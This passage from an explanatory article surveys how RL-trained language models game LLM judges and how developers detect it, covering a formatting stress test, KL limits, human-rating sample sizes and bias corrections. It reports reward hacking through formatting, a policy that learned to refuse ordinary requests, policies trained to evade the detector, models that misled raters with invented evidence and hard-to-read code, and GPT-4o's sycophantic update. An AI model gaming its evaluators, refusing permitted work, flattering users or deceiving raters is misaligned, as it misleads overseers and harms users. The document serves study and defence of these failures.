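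$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

and flags the response if $G$ exceeds 0.6. (A small constant prevents division by zero.) Suppose an answer full of bullet points scores 8. Plain versions average 6.8, while reworded versions with the same bullet points average 7.7. The falls are 1.2 and 0.3, so $G$ is 0.8 and the test flags the answer.

Akter and colleagues trained language models on four tasks, including summarization, with GPT-4 or a Llama model as judge. They combined the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks how closely the judge's scores match human ratings, and the other checks whether a response's reasoning supports its answer.

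The system's headline figures are 74.2% precision (the share of flagged responses that human annotators also considered gaming) and 78.6% recall (the share of gaming that the system caught). In the detailed results, these figures are for summarization with GPT-4 as judge. Across all tasks and judges, precision was 71.7% and recall 75.2%. Annotators found gaming in about 17% of responses, so among 1,000 responses the system would correctly flag about 129, wrongly flag 51 and miss 42 that were gaming.

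When the system detected gaming during training, the researchers reduced the scores of exploitative formats by 20%, switched judges or filtered the data. With these measures, the policy's win rate with human raters was 60.4%, compared with 52.1% without them. This is unusually direct evidence that an automated safeguard can improve the output people see.

The researchers also report that the alarm usually came three checkpoints before people could notice a decline. That claim is less secure because they had 1,200 human-labelled pairs for 32 experimental conditions with ten checkpoints each, or fewer than four pairs per checkpoint if spread evenly.

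The paper also gives 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for games and simulated robots. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures for six other detectors. None of those detectors works by altering outputs, so the figures aren't evidence for the stress test.

The stress test's main weakness is that it misses exploits that survive reformatting. It caught only 11–18% of responses with confident false statements, flattery or invented citations, while the detector that tracks agreement with human ratings caught 67–71%. Akter and colleagues say their system needs people mainly for calibration, but measuring how well a judge agrees with people about new responses requires new human ratings. The part of the system that catches the most serious exploits is therefore itself a human check.

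A gain that depends on format can be deserved. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers, for instance, tended to prefer responses with lists. Akter and colleagues used human labels to choose the threshold of 0.6, which helps separate formatting that people like from exploitation. They also tried a threshold that needs no labels, the 90th percentile of recent values of $G$. It performed almost as well in their tests, but it flags roughly the top tenth of responses whether or not the policy is exploiting the judge.

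Using the stress test to adjust rewards gives the policy another target to optimize against. When Akter and colleagues trained models to evade the test, its precision fell to 65.9% and its recall to 68.7%. A combination of detectors was more robust.

### Stopping early and limiting KL divergence

A limit on training protects against errors that nobody has identified. If a response's quality runs from 0 to 1, a result called Pinsker's inequality guarantees that average quality can't fall by more than

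$$\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}{2}}$$

At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the largest possible fall is 0.1. By 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything, and some of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs reached 150 nats. The same formula also limits improvement, so a KL limit strict enough to guarantee safety would prevent most of the benefit of training.

Best-of-n sampling has a more practical guarantee. Choosing from $n$ responses makes any particular kind of response at most $n$ times as likely. If the starting policy writes a harmful response once in 10,000 times, best-of-16 will select one no more than about once in 625 times.

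Between these extremes, a developer needs to know when people's approval peaks. In the earlier example of a judge that always rewards cheerful detail, human value was $x - x^2/8$. The starting policy's summaries averaged $x = 1.5$, and raising that average by $s$ produced a KL divergence of $2s^2$ nats. Approval peaked when the average reached 4, which is a rise of 2.5 and a KL divergence of 12.5 nats. If people tire of cheerful detail a little sooner, so that human value is $x - x^2/6$, approval peaks when the average reaches 3, at only 4.5 nats. A policy trained to 12.5 nats then loses 44% of its peak gain in human value.

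The judge's scores are identical in both cases. Its agreement with people about the starting policy's summaries is also identical, because both versions of human value rise throughout the range those summaries cover. The developer could determine the right stopping point only from human ratings of later summaries.

Checking the judge's scores on new prompts won't reveal overoptimization either, because an overoptimized policy earns high scores there too. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the gap between rewards on training and held-out problems was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from known answers. The researchers suggest that tricks for persuading a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does.

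Eisenstein and colleagues also observe that a KL penalty keeps a policy near its starting point without correcting the reward model's errors. Two other signals can suggest when to stop training, but neither measures whether people like the responses. The self-internalization gap shows when a policy has stopped getting better at following a rubric, and the agent that dated planted biases looks for exploits it can describe.

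### Relying on automated checks alone

The case for automated checks is strongest where human ratings are impractical. Akter and colleagues' system added about 2% to training time, and a held-out judge can assess every checkpoint. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a single attempt by an AI agent may produce millions of tokens, far too many for people to review quickly. Automated checks can also give a developer good reason to stop a run and investigate without human confirmation, for example if a held-out judge's scores collapse or a policy's gains disappear when its bullet points are removed.

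A clean result is much weaker evidence, because every safeguard depends on something that may itself be wrong or out of date.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of several judges | Other models | Errors of individual judges | Errors the judges share |
| Held-out judge | Another model | Exploits specific to the training judge | Weaknesses common to both judges |
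| Debate | A judge that recognizes valid criticism | Faults the judge overlooked | Faults the judge doesn't object to |
| Stress test | Earlier human labels | Gains from formatting | Exploits that survive reformatting |
| Early stopping or KL limit | Known answers, human ratings or another model to set the limit | Nothing by itself, but it limits all damage | Whether approval has already peaked |

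Combining safeguards helps if they fail on different responses. Three checks that each miss a quarter of exploits would together miss only 1.6% if their failures were independent. But if all the models have learned to rate a reassuring tone more highly than people do, a panel would approve the tone, a critic would gain nothing by objecting to it, and changing the format would not remove it. The chance of missing the problem would then be close to 100% for each check and for all three together.

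## When to ask people, how many, and what to show them

Human ratings can catch what automated checks miss, but they cost far more than a judge's verdicts, so a developer has to decide when to collect them, how many to buy and which responses to show. Good evidence supports showing raters the current policy's responses. The evidence about timing is patchier, and detecting a small decline takes more comparisons than many studies have collected.

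### When to ask

Comparing a judge with people before training is prudent because it rules out judges that plainly disagree with them. But good agreement at this stage predicts little about the results of training. Two of Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well but produced opposite results in training. An initial check therefore doesn't reduce the need for later ones.

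The evidence is strongest for checking with people during training, as the policy moves away from its starting point. Dubois and colleagues' simulated annotators rated the model as clearly better after training, but people didn't. The gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's also widened during the training of a role-playing model.

The spacing of the checks is a matter of judgment. Gao and colleagues found that gold scores change smoothly with the square root of the KL divergence, so it is reasonable to space checks evenly on that scale, for example at 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats. This puts more checks early in training, when most of the loss of appropriateness under medical rubrics occurred. The right distances depend on the training method, since KL figures aren't comparable between methods.

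A sudden jump in reward is a good reason to read some responses straight away. The jump in Su's experiment came mostly from wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the policy that learned to refuse ordinary requests also had a steep late rise in its scores. This reading takes little time, because a crude exploit is easy to find once it has spread. If a fifth of all responses share a pattern, a random sample of 30 will include at least three examples about 96% of the time. A smooth reward curve doesn't rule out an exploit, since some policies learn one gradually.

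Only modest evidence supports asking people about responses on which judges disagree. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested ways to choose which prompts should get a more trustworthy label. Choosing those on which a single judge was most uncertain captured 26% of the benefit of a perfect choice. Choosing those with a small gap between the judge's top scores worked poorly. Judges can also make the same errors, so people should label some responses picked at random.

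A check before release is the last chance to catch a bad policy. It comes too late to steer training, but a developer who saved earlier checkpoints can still go back to one that people prefer. The case for this check rests mostly on common sense, plus one well-documented failure at OpenAI.

### What to show the raters

A judge's agreement with a fixed test set goes out of date as models change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using mathematics problems with known answers. They fine-tuned three models as judges on responses from older and weaker models, using three training methods for each. Each judge saw one correct and one incorrect response by the same model and had to pick the correct one.

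All nine judges did worse on responses from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of that drop may be because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. But some of it was due to outdated training data, since judges trained on the newer models' responses beat those trained on the older models' responses by 0.3 to 7.6 points on the same test responses.

Judges were also less accurate on questions that hadn't appeared in their training than on new responses to familiar questions. The gap appeared in 17 of 18 comparisons and was as large as 10 points.

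Training against a judge pushes a policy's responses toward the judge's weaknesses. The newer models had not been trained against these judges, so a judge's old test results will probably become misleading sooner for a policy that is trained against it. Raters should therefore see responses that the current policy has just generated, to prompts like those it will receive in use.

They should also compare responses to the same prompt. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, since both sets of scores were lower for some prompts whichever model had answered.

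To measure the practical effect, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible improvement the judge's choices achieved:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best response} - \text{quality of a random choice}}$$

Suppose four responses have quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.74, so a judge whose choices average 0.77 recovers about 19% of the gap between a random choice and the best response. GPT-5's recovery was 21%, and it picked the best of the four 32% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. One reason these figures were low is that GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs.

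When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two responses directly instead of scoring each one separately, recovery on a set of matched pairs rose from 21% to 61%. Some easy pairs in that set inflated both figures. Direct comparison also did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test with four responses and a fixed budget. Easy examples can make any judge look good. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart.

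The reference scores came with the dataset and are only a proxy for quality, and Landesberg didn't train a policy. But the result matters for training because algorithms such as GRPO reinforce the responses that score above the average for their own prompt, so agreement about which prompts get better answers doesn't help them.

A developer can check whether the policy has improved by asking raters to compare its response with one from an earlier checkpoint, without telling them which is which. The developer can also check whether the judge's scores still match what people prefer by asking raters to compare two responses from the current policy that the judge scored differently.

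The second kind of pair can give an earlier warning. In the cheerful-detail example, the judge agreed with people on only half the pairs once the summaries were spread evenly around the amount people like best. Further training would therefore make the summaries worse, even though a comparison with earlier checkpoints would still look excellent. A sensible rule is to stop once the judge's choices among the current policy's responses match people's no better than chance. That rule follows from the example, but real judges may not behave so neatly.

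### How many comparisons

The standard error of a win rate $p$ from $n$ independent comparisons is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With the 805 instructions that Dubois and colleagues used, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points. A single win rate is therefore accurate to within about 3.5 points, 19 times out of 20.

Detecting a decline takes more data. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of size $\delta$, with the usual 5% significance level. The number of comparisons needed is roughly

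$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2}$$

If raters compare each checkpoint with the same reference model, both win rates are uncertain and $v$ is 0.5. If they compare two checkpoints directly, there is only one win rate and $v$ is 0.25. The costs below assume about $0.30 per comparison, which is what Dubois and colleagues paid in 2023.

| Fall to detect | Shared reference, comparisons per checkpoint | Cost per checkpoint | Direct contest, comparisons in total | Cost |
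|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | $117 | 190 | $57 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | $471 | 780 | $234 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | $2,940 | 4,900 | $1,470 |

In the direct contest, a 5-point fall means the later checkpoint wins 45% of the time. The two designs measure the same decline, because under the Bradley-Terry model a policy that wins 45% against the reference will also win 45% against a policy that ties with the reference. But the shared reference needs 1,570 comparisons at each checkpoint, or 3,140 in all, four times as many as the direct contest. In return, the shared reference lets the developer compare any two checkpoints later.

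With 805 comparisons per checkpoint and a shared reference, the chance of detecting a 5-point fall is only about 52%. A fall must be at least 7 points to be detected 80% of the time. Many published evaluations use fewer comparisons, so a finding of no decline often rules out only a large one. A tie in 200 direct comparisons is still compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 43% to 57%.

Ties raise the number of pairs needed. In Weng and colleagues' study, people called 41% of pairs a tie, and at that rate it takes about 1,300 pairs to get 780 clear choices. Asking five people about the same pair makes that pair's verdict more reliable, but it doesn't count as five independent comparisons, so new prompts are usually a better use of the money.

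Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If people's approval never changed, ten separate checks would still have about a 22% chance of showing at least one significant fall. Demanding stronger evidence at each check solves this, but raises the number of comparisons from 780 to about 1,330. A solution that needs fewer comparisons is to pause at the first significant fall and collect a second sample.

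About 190 pairs are enough to tell a judge that matches people's choices 60% of the time from one that does no better than chance. Detecting a drop in agreement from 75% to 65% takes more, about 330 pairs at each stage.

None of these amounts is large compared with the cost of training a leading model. At Lambert's estimated price per human label, a head-to-head test with 780 comparisons would cost between $780 and about $8,000. Raters with special expertise, or with enough time to check facts, could cost more.

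### Making a few human labels go further

A developer can combine a small number of human labels with many verdicts from a judge. The main method is prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to estimate the judge's average error and then subtracts it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate for a judge that assesses $n$ comparisons, plus $m$ others that people have also labelled:

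$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat Y_j - Y_j\big)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the policy's win rate according to the judge, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the verdicts of the judge and a person on the same pair, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose the judge gives the policy a 60% win rate over 5,000 comparisons. On 500 others, the judge gives it 61% and people give it 52%. The judge's win rate is 9 points too high on those 500, so the corrected win rate is 51%.

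The correction removes the judge's bias but has an error of its own. If $\theta$ is the true win rate, $p$ is the judge's, and $D$ is the share of pairs on which the judge and a person disagree, the variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{D - (p-\theta)^2}{m}$$

Judge verdicts are cheap, so a developer can collect enough of them to make the first term negligible. The second term can be larger than the variance from using the human labels alone, which is $0.25/m$ near a 50% win rate. If the judge has no overall bias, the correction helps only when the judge agrees with people on more than 75% of pairs. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's labels matched human preferences 68% of the time, which is below that threshold.

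A refined version of the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. The table shows how many human comparisons this version would need to match 780 without a judge, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and win rates near 50%.

| Judge's agreement with people | Human labels needed, simple correction | Human labels needed, weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 990 | 680 |
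| 75% | 780 | 590 |
| 80% | 620 | 500 |
| 90% | 310 | 280 |

For a typical judge of open-ended responses, the saving is therefore small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can do worse than ordinary statistics when human labels are very scarce, and sets a minimum of 15 labels for calculating anything at all. That is far too few to detect a 5-point decline. The same paper shows that skipping the correction leads to false positives, which is the greater danger.

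Most of these methods also assume that the developer chose the comparisons without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to cases where each result influences which models raters compare next.

The correction is valid only for the policy whose responses people labelled, so each checkpoint needs its own human labels. AlpacaFarm's simulated pool initially gave the policy a win rate about 8 points lower than people did. A developer who measured that gap before training and added it to the pool's later figure of 47% would have predicted a human win rate of about 54%, but the actual rate was 43%.

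Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, use mixed labels to train a reward model rather than to estimate a win rate. They warn that a judge whose errors cancel out on one set of comparisons can be badly biased on another, including a set that a developer has picked for being informative. Their method estimates people's preferences and the judge's bias together:

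$$P(\text{person prefers } y_1) = \sigma(X^\top\theta), \qquad P(\text{judge prefers } y_1) = \sigma(X^\top\theta + W^\top a)$$

$X$ describes how the two responses differ, and $\theta$ is how much people care about each difference. $W$ describes the features that the judge over- or undervalues, and $a$ is how far off it is on each one. Suppose the judge favours long answers. If the longer answer in a pair is also more accurate, we learn little from the judge's choice, because either quality could explain it. The method looks for pairs in which the two explanations predict different choices.

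Du and colleagues tested this method on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They calculated how far the policy implied by each reward model fell short of one based on a much larger set of human labels. With this method, the shortfall was 29% smaller than with a similar one that ignored the overlap between people's preferences and the judge's bias. Using only the new human labels made the initial reward model worse on average, so adding judge labels helped.

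However, the method predicted people's choices on new pairs only 58.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the similar method. It also relied on 8,575 earlier comparisons labelled by both people and judges, which are not counted in the budget of 32 to 512. The researchers didn't train a policy. A developer with a large archive of human labels may benefit, but the experiment doesn't show that a few dozen labels can keep up with a fast-changing policy.

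Developers can also use human labels to retrain the reward model during a run. Wolf and colleagues tested repeated retraining, with each round using new labels for the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. Combining the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest ones. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

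Starting each round from the original policy was the safest choice. A policy that had already overoptimized often failed to recover with further training, even with a better reward model. A developer who finds a decline should therefore go back to an earlier checkpoint as well as collect new labels.

A large reward model supplied the labels in this experiment. Labels from people could reduce annotator mismatch as well as reward-model error. At AlpacaFarm's price, four rounds of 1,000 labels would cost about $1,200.

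Developers can't fairly test a judge or reward model on the same labels they used to improve it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. The developers adjusted its instructions until it exactly matched senior engineers' ratings on 80% of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 directories, which included those 15, it matched on 52%. That implies a match rate of about 41% on the other 39.

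Overfitting is the likely explanation, though the comparison with people isn't clean, because engineers had rated only the original 15 directories and a language model tuned to their ratings had supplied the other ratings. The sample was also so small that an observed 80% is compatible with a true rate as low as 52%. Whatever the cause, the developers could not have relied on the first figure. It is safer to split the human labels at the start, use one part to adjust the judge, and keep the other for a single final test.

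Wahi also describes an automated system that rewrote a judge's instructions and kept whichever version came closest to the reference ratings. One version replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software recorded a 3 for everything. The average error still fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because most human ratings were near the middle of the scale, and the system chose this version. A person noticed the problem by reading the instructions.

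### When people are misled too

Human approval is also only a proxy for quality, and training can exploit people's mistakes as it exploits a judge's. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They used models of human judgment to reward the answers. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

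The researchers then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 students with programming experience. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They didn't know whether the response came from the original or the trained model.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong responses that people accepted, before training | After training |
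|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preference model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved on either task. Raters spent at least as long on the trained models' responses, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the raters wrote.

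The rewards here imitated human judgment rather than coming from a prompted LLM judge. But Zhou's self-trained policy became more convincing to several judges without becoming more accurate, which suggests that training on a judge's scores can produce the same habit. If the same arguments mislead both people and judges, a human check like this one would approve the policy. Wen and colleagues also warn that developers who read a few examples can be fooled in the same way. Spot checks are good for finding needless refusals or strange formatting, but much less reliable for finding persuasive mistakes.

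Raters should do better with more time and better tools. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions, so people were able to do the task. The programs had an average of 34 tests each, which exposed errors that a few simple tests missed. Wen and colleagues didn't measure how much more time or better tools would help the same raters. They found that models trained on correctness itself misled people far less often.

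For factual or technical responses, a developer needs some raters with relevant knowledge, enough time, and access to sources, tests or known answers. Such ratings are expensive. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgment of an answer and up to $9 for one of a program, which is 10 to 30 times AlpacaFarm's price per comparison. But a careful check can be small. If experts identify about 65 wrong responses from each of two checkpoints, and ordinary raters judge the same responses quickly, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as the one from 41% to 65%, which would show that the ordinary ratings had become less trustworthy.

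We can't tell from facts alone whether a response is good for the person who reads it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had trained the update with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. This probably weakened the main reward's influence, which had limited flattery.

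Automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and no evaluation before release measured it. OpenAI considered the testers' doubts but released the update because of the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong.

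More ratings of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the users who tried the model did like it. A brief trial was a poor guide to what would be good for them over time. The testers had the advantage of long experience with earlier models and written standards for how the model should behave. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when the figures look good, and to invite some users to try certain models earlier and give direct feedback.

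This is a single case, and it became public because the testers were right. Nobody outside the company knows how often the testers' doubts prove unfounded, so it would be a mistake to let every vague concern stop a release. But a developer can test such concerns. For flattery, it can write prompts in which a user is wrong or about to do something rash, then ask raters who know the facts to compare the old and new models' responses. About 190 comparisons would be enough to detect a 10-point difference.
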